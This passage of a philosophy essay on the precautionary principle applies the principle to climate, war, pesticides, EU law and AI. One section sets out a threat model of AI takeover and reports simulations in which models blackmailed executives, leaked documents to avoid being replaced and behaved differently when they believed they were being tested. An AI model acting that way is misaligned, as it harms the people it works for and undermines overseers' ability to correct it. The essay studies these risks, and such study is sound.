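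Turner and Hartzell point out the opposite mistake, which Manson did not discuss. A knowledge condition can be so strict that it excludes cases of scientific uncertainty, which the principle was meant to cover. Requiring a precedent would exclude any new danger. It would always exclude human extinction, because no one would be left after the first case to apply the principle.

The European Environment Agency likewise discusses the problem of waiting for very strong evidence before accepting that an exposure causes harm, and the use of different strengths of evidence for different purposes. Scientists have good reason to be strict before accepting a claim, because a false one will mislead later research. But for a regulator, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. Most people would similarly prefer antivirus software that sometimes flags a harmless program to software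 that lets a malicious one through.

Many people also think the standard should fall as the possible harm gets worse. Carter and Peterson argue in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that this leads to a dilemma. If the standard stays the same for every harm, defenders of precaution cannot explain why a massive, irreversible catastrophe deserves special treatment. If it falls with severity, somebody must decide whose view of severity counts. An environmental regulator considers the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon grave, while a construction company that wants to build there considers it minor. Lowering the standard whenever anyone considers a harm severe would lower it in almost every case.

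This is a difficulty in the salmon case, but it matters less for the worst harms. The regulator and the construction company would both call the deaths of many millions of people severe. When legislators write the harm condition for lesser harms, they have to decide whose interests count and defend that decision politically.

Carter and Peterson also point out that "How strong is the evidence?" combines two questions, how likely the activity is to cause the harm and how well anyone knows that likelihood. A regulator might be certain that one project has a modest chance of wiping out a species, and have weak grounds for believing that another project would very probably do so. It is not obvious which project deserves the stricter rule.

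Steel's favoured wording requires a mechanism but no particular probability, so regulators can use it even when nobody can estimate the odds. But a mechanism can be plausible even when its outcome is extremely unlikely. Resnik accepts this, and says that people may count a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. A regulator who finds that hard to accept could add a *de minimis* cutoff for cases where someone can show that the probability is negligible.

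### A mechanism for losing control of AI

The best-known account of how people might lose control of AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt or strictly regulate the development of advanced systems. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises the institute's argument that AI that surpasses human intelligence will pursue goals that conflict with human well-being, seek control and resources to achieve them, and disempower or kill people, either deliberately or as a side effect. The idea that AI might speed up its own improvement dates back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good called it an "intelligence explosion".

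To compare this account with the evidence, it helps to divide it into steps:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and new systems become more capable faster than people learn to check them.
2. Training produces a system with goals that its developers did not intend, and their tests do not reveal this.
3. The system resists correction and acquires resources, since both are useful for almost any goal.
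4. The system is capable enough to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research became much stronger in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

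METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The first step also requires showing that checking has fallen behind, which these findings do not establish.

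The best-known evidence on unintended behaviour comes from simulations. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave sixteen models from several developers ordinary business goals and access to email in fictional companies. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, or that its aims now conflicted with the goal they had been given. In at least some runs, models from every developer blackmailed an executive, leaked confidential documents or did something similar. Direct instructions not to do these things made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

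Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. This gives some support to the second and third steps, since the developers wanted neither the blackmail nor the resistance to being replaced. But the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other ways of reaching the goal, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it judged that the situation was real than when it judged that it was a test, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

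Nobody has observed the fourth step. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Assessments of particular models have been similar. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low.

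### Is the mechanism scientifically plausible?

A sceptic can argue that this falls well short of the ozone case. Molina and Rowland relied on chemical reactions that other scientists could measure in a laboratory, whereas the AI mechanism relies on general claims about what capable systems with the wrong goals would do. Those claims do not specify how capable a system must be to escape control or how often training will produce such goals, so it is hard to say what observation would refute the mechanism. The evidence for its steps comes from separate studies, and nobody has shown the steps working together.

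The sceptic can also question the evidence for the speed-up. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmark figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to more complex work. A model could improve quickly at such tasks without getting better at outwitting people who are trying to shut it down.

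Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a different complaint, from scholars who reject catastrophic scenarios as speculative and want regulators to focus on present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. This is mainly an argument about priorities. A government might accept it and still need to know whether the mechanism behind a catastrophic scenario is plausible.

The sceptic is right that the AI mechanism is unconfirmed and less precise than the ozone one. But unlike the god who punishes prudence, it is not made up. By Resnik's criteria, it does badly on precision but has a partial precedent, since models have already chosen harmful actions that their developers did not want, though only in simulations. A regulator cannot reasonably wait for an example of the fourth step, because the first clear example might be the catastrophe itself. Somebody could say the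 same about any imaginary doomsday, so this argument has force only because there is some evidence for the earlier steps.

The threat therefore meets a knowledge condition that requires a plausible mechanism and some evidence for parts of it, but not one that requires a precedent for the whole process or a tested model of it. The stricter condition would also have excluded ozone depletion in 1974.

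### A threshold that a forecast can meet

Anthropic's safety policy contains an unusual knowledge condition. The threshold is the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and it applies whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current models.

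A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because that judgement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

If the policy had required an observed doubling instead of a forecast, METR's figures would not have been enough for an official who wanted to be 95% confident. The benchmark figure is 1.9, and its confidence interval includes values above and below two. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional speed, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The official would have to wait for more data, and in the meantime each model would help to build the next. Steel's meta-precautionary principle is meant to prevent this sort of delay.

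Anthropic's earlier reports illustrate the problem. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size and framing. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the August report was less definite. In that version, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible.

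METR calculated from numbers in that private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its review of the August report, METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a rule that treats the two numbers differently is making a distinction based mostly on noise. Allowing a forecast to count makes the rule less sensitive to such small differences.

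Forecasts can also easily go further than their data support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own further development, less than a year away. He thinks that such a rapid change would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The speed-up that METR measured covers about one year, and so short a trend is compatible with many different futures. A regulator who accepts forecasts should therefore ask what data they extend and what result would count against them, because otherwise the knowledge condition could again require little more than a possibility of harm.

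Even a reliable forecast of faster research would support only the first step of the mechanism. METR could therefore find that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold and still agree that the catastrophic risk was low. An early threshold gives people time to act before the later steps become possible, but crossing it is not evidence that a model has the wrong goals or could defeat attempts to stop it.

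Outsiders cannot fully check either the forecast or the measurement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its general conclusions, and said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. If regulators may act only on public evidence, a company can prevent the knowledge condition from being met by withholding what it knows, even if it does so for good commercial or safety reasons.

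According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that the burden of proof affects how much information exists. Companies have a reason to investigate their activity if they must show it is safe, but a reason not to if they may proceed until someone proves harm. A knowledge condition for AI could take account of this by giving regulators confidential access to the evidence, or by not counting missing evidence in the developer's favour.

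## Testing the precaution by the standard that recommends it

Once regulators have written down a harm condition and a knowledge condition, they can check a proposed remedy against Steel's consistency requirement. The requirement is easy to turn into a list of steps, though Steel does not present it as one.

1. Name the precaution, including whom it covers and how long it lasts.
2. List its counter-risks, which are the harms that the precaution itself might cause.
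3. Ask of each counter-risk whether it is as bad as the harm condition requires, and whether the evidence for it is as good as the knowledge condition requires.
4. If no counter-risk meets both conditions, the precaution passes.
5. If one does, narrow the measure or change the conditions, and run the test again. Any change to the conditions applies to the original threat as well as to the counter-risks.

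A counter-risk has to meet both conditions to count. A small drawback that is certain to occur does not make a precaution fail, and neither does a terrible outcome for which there is no evidence.

The antidepressant that may raise the risk of breast cancer shows how the steps work. If the harm condition is that some patients die, a ban on the drug fails the test, because untreated depression can also kill patients and the evidence for that is better than the evidence that the drug raises the risk of cancer.

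The regulator could try a narrower measure, such as having doctors offer a different antidepressant first to women with a family history of breast cancer and prescribe the suspect drug only if the other one does not help. Nobody would go without treatment. The regulator would still have to test this measure, because a patient at risk of suicide could lose several weeks finding out that the substitute does not work for her. An exception for severe cases would address that risk, and the measure might then pass.

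Many patients would still take the suspect drug under this rule, and some of them might get cancer. The rule does not fail the consistency test for that reason, because the drug would cause those cancers, not the rule. The test covers only harm that a precaution adds, so a precaution can pass while doing very little good.

### A carbon tax

In Steel's treatment of climate change, the precaution that passes is a large cut in greenhouse gas emissions. His favoured version of the principle requires a plausible mechanism and a catastrophic outcome. Emissions meet both conditions because greenhouse gases trap heat, and many millions of people could suffer severely in a hotter climate. A government could make this cut with a carbon tax, a charge on fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release.

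The main counter-risk is damage to the economy. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson quotes an estimate of a loss of 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel denies that a loss of this size would be a catastrophe. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, even a 3.5% loss would delay reaching a given level of output by less than two years. The tax does not meet the harm condition, so the same version of the principle does not recommend against it.

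The estimate predates Steel's 2015 book, so it illustrates his argument but is a poor guide to what a tax would cost now. A much higher estimate could change the result.

Manson's complaint that Steel offers no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one is especially serious here, because the test depends on applying the same harm condition to both sides. Steel counts the people climate change might harm, but he measures the harm of the tax as a share of world output. Even an average loss of 3.5% could cause many millions of people to suffer severely if it fell mostly on families who could then no longer afford to cook or heat their homes.

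Regulators can avoid the problem by counting people on both sides. They would ask how many people the tax might leave in severe hardship, and how good the evidence is. If the answer is many millions, they could narrow the measure by returning the revenue to poor households, and test it again. A tax designed this way would probably pass, but the percentage alone does not show this.

Manson imagines the tax causing an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. This scenario does not make the tax fail the test, because nobody has described a plausible series of steps from a loss of a few per cent to a collapse.

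Steel and Manson also disagree about what belongs on the list of side effects. Steel criticises risk trade-off analysis, a method that compares the risks a regulation reduces with those it creates. He says its advocates count only the harmful side effects of regulation, when a fair method would also count the good ones. Manson answers that the fault is in how people use the method, not in the method itself.

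The list of counter-risks in step 2 could easily become one-sided in the same way. Suppose a critic says a carbon tax would make heating more expensive and some people would die of cold. The tax would also reduce smoke from burning coal, which kills people too. It seems fair to subtract the lives saved by cleaner air before asking whether the deaths meet the harm condition. Other kinds of benefits, such as new jobs in wind power, should not cancel out deaths in this test, because the harm condition does not measure jobs.

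### A preventive war

Steel's example of something the principle may be unable to justify is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which he calls a preemptive war. Many writers use "preemptive" only for an attack on an enemy who is about to strike, and call a war against a more distant danger "preventive."

Supporters of the invasion of Iraq reasoned in a precautionary way, since they did not want to wait for proof of a threat. They feared that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones, and might use them or give them to terrorists.

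Suppose the harm condition is the violent death of many thousands of people, and the knowledge condition is a plausible mechanism. The feared Iraqi attack meets both, but so does the invasion. Wars often kill many thousands of people, and the evidence for this was much better than the evidence that Iraq would attack. So this version of the principle recommends against the invasion as well as for it.

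A stricter knowledge condition would not help the supporters, because it would exclude the feared attack before it excluded the deaths in the war. They could instead raise the harm condition to millions of deaths, as in a nuclear attack on several cities, and argue that an invasion would kill fewer.

This defence has a weakness if the enemy already has the weapons. Rulers who expect to lose power in an invasion have little reason not to use them, so the invasion might bring about the attack it was meant to prevent. The more seriously supporters take the threat, the more seriously they have to take this counter-risk. The defence is stronger if the enemy is still years away from having a nuclear weapon. Opponents could then argue that the invasion would lead other countries to build nuclear weapons to protect themselves. That is also plausible, but the effect would be slower and less direct.

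The invasion therefore fails under any harm condition that an ordinary war would meet. It might pass if the condition were set just above the harm the war was likely to do, but that is a reason to be suspicious of the condition.

Narrowing the measure works better. United Nations inspectors were looking for weapons in Iraq until shortly before the invasion. More inspections would have addressed the same threat without killing thousands of people, so they would have passed the test under the original conditions.

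### When acting and not acting both meet the conditions

Sometimes a counter-risk meets the conditions and nobody can find a narrower measure that avoids it. That version of the principle then cannot determine whether regulators should take the precaution, so they have to decide on other grounds.

Munthe and Steel disagree about what is wrong with a version of the precautionary principle that never justifies anything. Steel says that the consistency requirement eliminates versions that ban everything. Munthe thinks this is a mistake, because the requirement applies to precautions, not to versions. A version that always fails the test is only inert, like the rule "do not needlessly torture unicorns", which may be valid even though nobody will ever need to apply it. Munthe separately requires that a plausible version not systematically ban every option.

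Munthe is right that consistency alone does not eliminate an inert version, but Steel's meta-precautionary principle often can, because it excludes versions that turn scientific uncertainty into paralysis. It excludes a version that requires only that a danger be possible, which is inert because every option has some uncertain danger. It is less useful against a version that is inert because both dangers are well known, since the regulators' choice is then hard for reasons other than uncertainty.

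The meta-precautionary principle also limits what regulators may do when a version of the precautionary principle provides no guidance. Suppose a vaccine protects people from a deadly outbreak, but a few early reports link it to fatal reactions. Either withdrawing the vaccine or continuing to use it might cause deaths. A rule of always waiting until they know more would make uncertainty a reason for inaction, so officials need a different rule.

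They do not have to withdraw the vaccine. They could roughly estimate how many people the vaccine and the outbreak would each kill, and continue vaccinating because the outbreak would probably kill far more. Their decision would look to an outsider like a decision to wait, but they would have a reason for it and know what evidence should change their minds. If reports of fatal reactions multiplied, for instance, they could redo the estimates and stop.

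The other rule could be minimax regret, cost-benefit analysis with rough probabilities, or lexical utility, which ranks options by their chance of catastrophe before considering ordinary costs. Steel and Bartha (2023) use lexical utility in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* to study how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. Stefánsson (2024) raises a general difficulty for the method in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*.

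### Conditions chosen to suit the answer

Regulators may adjust both conditions, so those who already want a ban can look for conditions that the ban's side effects narrowly fail to meet. This would make the test too easy to pass.

Imagine a country that sprays an insecticide against malaria. Studies on animals suggest that the insecticide might cause 10,000 deaths from cancer. Public health records from years without spraying suggest that a ban might cause 6,000 deaths from malaria. The result depends on the version of the principle:

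| Deaths required | Evidence required | Does the cancer risk count? | Does the malaria risk count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Animal studies or better | Yes | No | Ban the insecticide |
| 5,000 | Animal studies or better | Yes | Yes | No advice |
| 5,000 | Records of human deaths | No | Yes | Keep spraying |

Each row applies the same conditions to both sides, as Steel requires. But the ban passes in the first row, and continued spraying, as a precaution against malaria, passes in the third. Someone who wanted either result could therefore choose a version that supports it.

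The problem is general. Suppose people can rank all harms by severity and all evidence by strength. A supporter of a precaution can then set the harm condition at the exact severity of the threat, and the knowledge condition at the exact strength of the evidence for it. These are the strictest conditions that the threat meets. A counter-risk meets them only if it is at least as severe as the threat and at least as well supported. If no counter-risk meets both conditions, some version of the principle will justify the precaution.

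If the conditions can be chosen freely, the test excludes a precaution only when its counter-risk is at least as severe as the threat and at least as well supported by evidence. The invasion of Iraq fails in this way if the feared attack would have killed no more people than the war. In the insecticide case, the cancer risk is more severe but the malaria risk is better supported, so neither the ban nor continued spraying fails under every choice of conditions.

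Steel's two-step procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, removes much of this freedom because the safety target determines the standard of evidence. If the target is to avoid any policy that might kill 10,000 people, animal studies are enough evidence and the procedure leads to the ban. If the threshold is 5,000 deaths, animal studies count against both spraying and the ban, so the regulators move to the next standard, records of human deaths, and keep spraying.

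In this second result, the regulators ignore the cancer risk only because the evidence for it is weaker, and a critic could object that this makes uncertainty a reason for inaction. But they are acting against another serious threat, and they have to choose between the two somehow. Preferring the better-supported danger is defensible as long as they also pay for research on the cancer risk and look for a safer insecticide. It would be harder to defend if the cancer risk were a thousand times larger.

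The procedure gives one answer for each target but no way to choose the target. In this example, changing the target from 10,000 lives to 5,000 reverses the policy. Munthe's complaint that Steel avoids the ethical question of how much safety to aim for therefore applies fully here.

According to Boyer, an appendix to Steel's book formalises the combination of harm condition, knowledge condition and precaution, and includes "an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions" of the principle. A uniqueness theorem shows that at most one thing satisfies a given set of requirements. Such a theorem can answer the objection only if its requirements also specify how severe a harm must be, and mathematics cannot supply that judgement.

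Steel does not claim that one setting is right for every case. Boyer admires the theorem but concludes that Steel's proposal is not a ready-made decision rule and that applying it requires value judgements.

Regulators can notice hand-picked conditions more easily if they vary the conditions slightly and see whether the result changes. A carbon tax passes under a wide range of harm conditions because climate change is much more harmful than the tax, unless the tax causes severe hardship on a vast scale. The insecticide ban passes only if the required number of deaths lies between 6,000 and 10,000, a range so narrow that the result deserves little confidence.

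Regulators can also ask whether they would accept the same conditions in other cases. If an agency ignores 6,000 malaria deaths because they fall below its threshold, it should also ignore 6,000 deaths from a chemical spill. This is consistency across cases, a requirement from law and policy that like risks be treated alike. It is separate from Steel's test, because a precaution can pass that test under conditions the agency uses in no other case.

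### How people misuse the test

Even with reasonable conditions, people can get the answer they want by describing the counter-risks badly, and opponents of a measure often name ones that are too vague to test. Someone who says a pause in AI development would "hold back progress" has not yet named a harm, while someone who says it would delay a particular cancer treatment has. The OECD says that the precautionary principle is not intended for "hypothetical effects or imaginary risk" and should rest on a scientific examination. Since the consistency test applies the same conditions to both sides, a counter-risk needs the same kind of support, and whoever proposes one should be able to say who would be harmed and how.

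Lost opportunities are a difficult case because money spent on a precaution cannot also pay for hospitals, so every expensive precaution might lead to deaths somewhere. Kramer and colleagues propose counting such opportunity costs as harms. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) finds a potentially devastating implication in their proposal.

Counting the deaths that regulatory spending may cause could put even Steel's example of a successful precaution in doubt. In a rough calculation for a world economy of $100 trillion, a carbon tax that reduced output by 1% would cost $1 trillion a year. At the disputed rate that Sunstein mentions, one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending, the tax would cause about 138,000 deaths a year, and more than a million within eight years.

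The calculation is weak evidence against the tax, since an estimate about regulation in one rich country may not hold for a tax on the whole world. Climate change would also make people poorer, so the same calculation would attribute deaths to climate change too.

But opportunity costs are sometimes specific. If a health ministry with a fixed budget has to close a clinic to pay for a water filter, the patients who would lose care belong on the list of counter-risks. If nobody can say what else the money would have paid for, it is better to treat the expense as an ordinary cost and consider it when choosing among the precautions that pass.

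Supporters of a measure can make it look harmless by splitting it into parts. Suppose a government wants to ban thirty pesticides and tests each ban separately. Each one would reduce the harvest by 1%, far too little to cause a famine, so each passes. Together they could reduce it by a quarter or more, because farmers would also run out of substitutes. The government should test the thirty bans as one measure.

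Companies can split an activity in the same way. The owner of any power station can truthfully say that the station's emissions alone will not cause a climate catastrophe. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics could say much the same, since a single prescription adds almost nothing to bacterial resistance.

Regulators should therefore describe the activity and the precaution on the same scale, and make that scale large enough to include the harm. For antibiotics, this means comparing the infections that a policy of prescribing them would prevent with the resistance it would cause. It is not always obvious how many decisions to group together, and some decision rules recommend one thing when each decision is considered alone and another when all of them are considered together.

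People can also change the knowledge condition partway through the test, by requiring stronger evidence for one side's harms than for the other's. A manufacturer may demand proof from human patients that its chemical causes cancer, then present its forecast of job losses as fact. Campaigners may accept a laboratory result as enough evidence against the chemical but demand proof that a ban would hurt anyone.

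Experts can estimate a threat and a counter-risk by different standards without intending to mislead. Toxicologists often build a large safety margin into their estimates, while economists usually report the figure they think most likely. A regulator who compares the two is comparing a cautious estimate of the threat with a best guess at the counter-risk. Asking both groups for a best guess and a bad but plausible case would make their figures more comparable.

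There is no common scale for evidence from different fields, such as an animal experiment and an economic model, but regulators can ask the same questions about both, such as whether anyone can describe the steps that lead to the harm and whether something similar has happened before. They can also imagine the evidence reversed. A regulator who would not ban a chemical on the basis of a single animal study should not accept one as proof that the substitute is too dangerous to use.

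## Choosing a measure in proportion to the threat

Several measures may pass the consistency test for the same threat. Suppose a pesticide might kill the fish in a country's rivers, and regulators have found three measures that would do no comparable harm.

| Measure | Cost per year | Pesticide kept out of rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | $1 million | 20% |
| Unsprayed strip along every river | $20 million | 90% |
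| Ban | $200 million | 100% |

If all three measures are candidates, Steel's efficiency requirement favours the cheapest, the label, which would let most of the pesticide through. Regulators can avoid that result by stating in advance what kind of precaution they want. For catastrophes, Steel favours a version that calls for phasing out the activity or significantly restricting it. A label does neither, so under that wording only the strip and the ban would qualify, and the efficiency requirement would favour the strip.

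Efficiency therefore rules out a ban when a strip is enough, but it doesn't determine whether a strip is enough. The remaining 10% of the pesticide might still kill the fish in small streams, and someone has to decide whether saving them is worth another $180 million a year. Munthe calls what people give up for safety the "price of precaution".

Efficiency also doesn't depend on who pays. The strip's $20 million cost might be trivial for the country but ruinous for a few hundred farms beside the rivers.

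### The European Commission's criteria

The European Union has a longer list of requirements. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the EU's executive intends to use the principle. One of its aims was to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. It has five main criteria for a precautionary measure:

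- *Proportionality*: the measure should match the level of protection that the authorities have chosen. It should not aim at zero risk, and regulators should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well.
- *Non-discrimination*: regulators should treat comparable situations alike unless they have objective grounds for a difference.
- *Consistency*: the measure should be similar in scope and nature to measures already taken in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
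- *Examination of benefits and costs*: regulators should compare the consequences of acting and not acting, in both the short and the long term.
- *Review*: regulators should re-examine the measure as the science develops, and change it if necessary.

Non-discrimination would prevent a government from restricting an imported pesticide while leaving an equally dangerous domestic one on sale. Review makes a mistake less harmful, because a farmer who loses a useful pesticide for three years loses less than one who loses it for good. Review also requires somebody to do the research. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Applegate (2002) treats such review as a basic element of precaution, since any action taken under uncertainty is tentative.

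The criteria allow very mild measures. The Commission mentions funding research and informing the public, and accepts that the right response is sometimes to do nothing. It also says that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

Proportionality, in this list, compares a measure with a chosen level of protection, so, like efficiency, it doesn't determine what that level should be. A government that decides to protect every stream can call the pesticide ban proportionate, while one that cares only about large rivers can call the strip proportionate. The examination of benefits and costs somewhat discourages extreme choices, but the Commission calls the judgement of acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility".

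### What the EU courts ask

When somebody challenges an EU measure as disproportionate, judges ask three questions:

1. Suitability: can the measure help to achieve its aim?
2. Necessity: could a less burdensome measure achieve the aim equally well?
3. Balance: are the burdens out of proportion to the aim?

Where an EU institution has broad discretion, judges review its answers to these questions only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear breach of the limits on that discretion.

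For example, in 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. It banned many outdoor uses on crops that attract bees, but still allowed use in greenhouses and some spraying after flowering. The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta asked the EU's General Court to annul the restrictions, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation.

*The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) reports that three new studies had raised concerns about pesticide doses too small to kill bees outright. For example, fewer foraging bees found their way back to the hive. The EU had also tightened its approval rules to require that pesticides have no unacceptable effects on bee colonies. The court upheld the restrictions.

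The companies also objected to a ban on selling and sowing seeds already treated with the insecticides. The judges found that no milder measure would have worked. Without the ban, farmers could have kept sowing existing stocks in countries that had not yet passed their own rules.

The court was more lenient about balance. *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018) explains that the judges required the Commission to examine costs and benefits but not to calculate them precisely or write a formal report. Precise figures would usually be impossible because they depend on facts that nobody yet knows. Several countries had already suspended some uses of the insecticides, and none had reported damage to farming or the environment. The judges let the Commission infer from this that any damage was insignificant, although one of the companies complained that nobody had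 looked for it.

On the same day, the court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by the manufacturer BASF. The Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting fipronil with those of taking no action, and the judges held that this omission breached the precautionary principle itself.

Under the two judgments, regulators may act with only a rough knowledge of what a precaution will cost, but they must consider the cost. Bayer appealed and lost in 2021. By then the Commission had adopted stricter guidance for itself, which calls for an impact assessment whenever it invokes the precautionary principle.

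### The PARC tests

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2024) proposes a procedure that addresses the question efficiency leaves open. He designed it for beings that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Such beings include insects, human fetuses, unresponsive patients and future AI systems. The procedure could also be used for other risks, and many of Birch's examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic.

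A panel of about 150 citizens, chosen at random to represent the population, considers a shortlist of feasible measures over about six days. Experts explain the facts, and the panel debates each measure and votes. A measure is proportionate if it passes four tests, known by their initials as PARC.

The panel first asks whether each measure is permissible in principle, and removes those that would be wrong in all circumstances. Lawyers exclude measures that violate absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured or enslaved. Other rights may be restricted for a good enough reason, as lockdowns restricted freedom of movement, so few measures fail on legal grounds. The panel may also reject a lawful measure that departs too far from people's shared values, and Birch gives the example of a coercive programme of mandatory vaccination.

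**Adequacy.** The measure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible measure can do that, it must reduce the risk as much as a permissible measure can. Experts estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk and how confident they are, using phrases with agreed meanings so that "unlikely" always covers the same range of probabilities. The panel decides what level of risk is acceptable.

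**Reasonable necessity** means that the measure must not impose harms or costs beyond what is reasonably necessary for adequacy. Birch mentions that in 2018 the EU banned three neonicotinoids linked to the collapse of bee colonies, rather than all neonicotinoids or all synthetic pesticides. He takes no view on whether the narrower ban was enough.

**Consistency.** The panel must be able to reconcile the measure with how people treat other risks, including any new risks that the measure creates.

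Because adequacy comes before necessity, the panel in the pesticide example would reject the warning label before comparing prices. If the panel decided that the strip made the rivers safe enough, it would then reject the ban as unnecessary. If it insisted on protecting every stream, only the ban would be adequate.

The second half of the adequacy test is harder to accept. Suppose the chance of a disease outbreak is 20%, and a panel will accept no more than 1%. A cheap measure would cut the chance to 6%, and an enormously expensive one would cut it to 5%. Neither reaches 1%, so only the expensive measure is adequate, because it comes closer. The necessity test compares only adequate measures, so it excludes the cheap one. The expensive measure might still fail the consistency test if it did serious harm. Otherwise the panel would have to pay a vast sum to lower the chance by one more percentage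 point, or admit that it could accept a 6% chance.

### Different meanings of consistency

Steel, the Commission and Birch all require consistency, but they compare the measure with different things.

| | What the measure must be consistent with |
|---|---|
| Steel | The version of the principle that recommends it |
| Commission | Similar measures already taken |
| Birch | Past policy, other measures proposed at the same time, and responses to any new risk it creates |

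A measure can pass Steel's test and fail the Commission's, or the reverse. For example, banning one mildly dangerous pesticide may harm nobody seriously, but it is inconsistent with existing policy if five equally dangerous ones stay on sale with only a label. A government that has often invaded other countries on slight evidence would be following precedent if it did so again, but the new invasion could still cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

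Birch thinks the Commission gives precedent too much weight, especially when evidence is changing fast. His panel may break with past policy if it can justify the break. He also wants measures adopted together to be consistent with each other, unlike those of the British government in the summer of 2020, when it encouraged people to eat in restaurants while preparing for a second wave of infections.

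Birch credits Steel with the idea that a precaution should not create a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it. If a precaution does create such a threat, then on Steel's account the version of the principle in question cannot justify the precaution. Birch's procedure goes further by having the panel look for another measure that deals with both threats and, if there is none, decide which is worse. Closing schools during the pandemic was such a case, because it slowed the virus but harmed children's education and mental health. The British government kept schools open during the lockdown of November 2020, then closed them in January 2021 when a new variant was spreading quickly.

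### Precautions for AI that might be sentient

Birch calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is detailed enough to help people design precautions. A system that falls short but might qualify after more research is an *investigation priority*. In 2024 he thought no AI system was yet a sentience candidate, but he classed large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as investigation priorities.

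A language model's behaviour is poor evidence of feeling, because the model learns from human writing and can produce the words of somebody in pain whether or not it feels anything. Birch therefore wants researchers to look inside the models for the kinds of processing that theories of consciousness associate with experience, though he says nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a drastic precaution, a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that people could create vast numbers of suffering systems before noticing that they can suffer. Birch compares this with factory farming, where a ban in the 1950s on breeding very fast-growing chickens would have been much easier than ending the industry now.

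Deciding what to ban is difficult. A ban limited to research with a clear route to sentience would cover simple simulations of animal nervous systems but miss the language models that people worry about. If it included language models, it would cover nearly all AI research. Birch thinks the ban deserves discussion but may go beyond what is reasonably necessary.

His alternative is a licensing scheme. A company would need a licence if it was trying to create sentience candidates, or if its work carried even a small risk of creating them. To get one, it would have to follow a code of practice, for which Birch tentatively suggests four rules:

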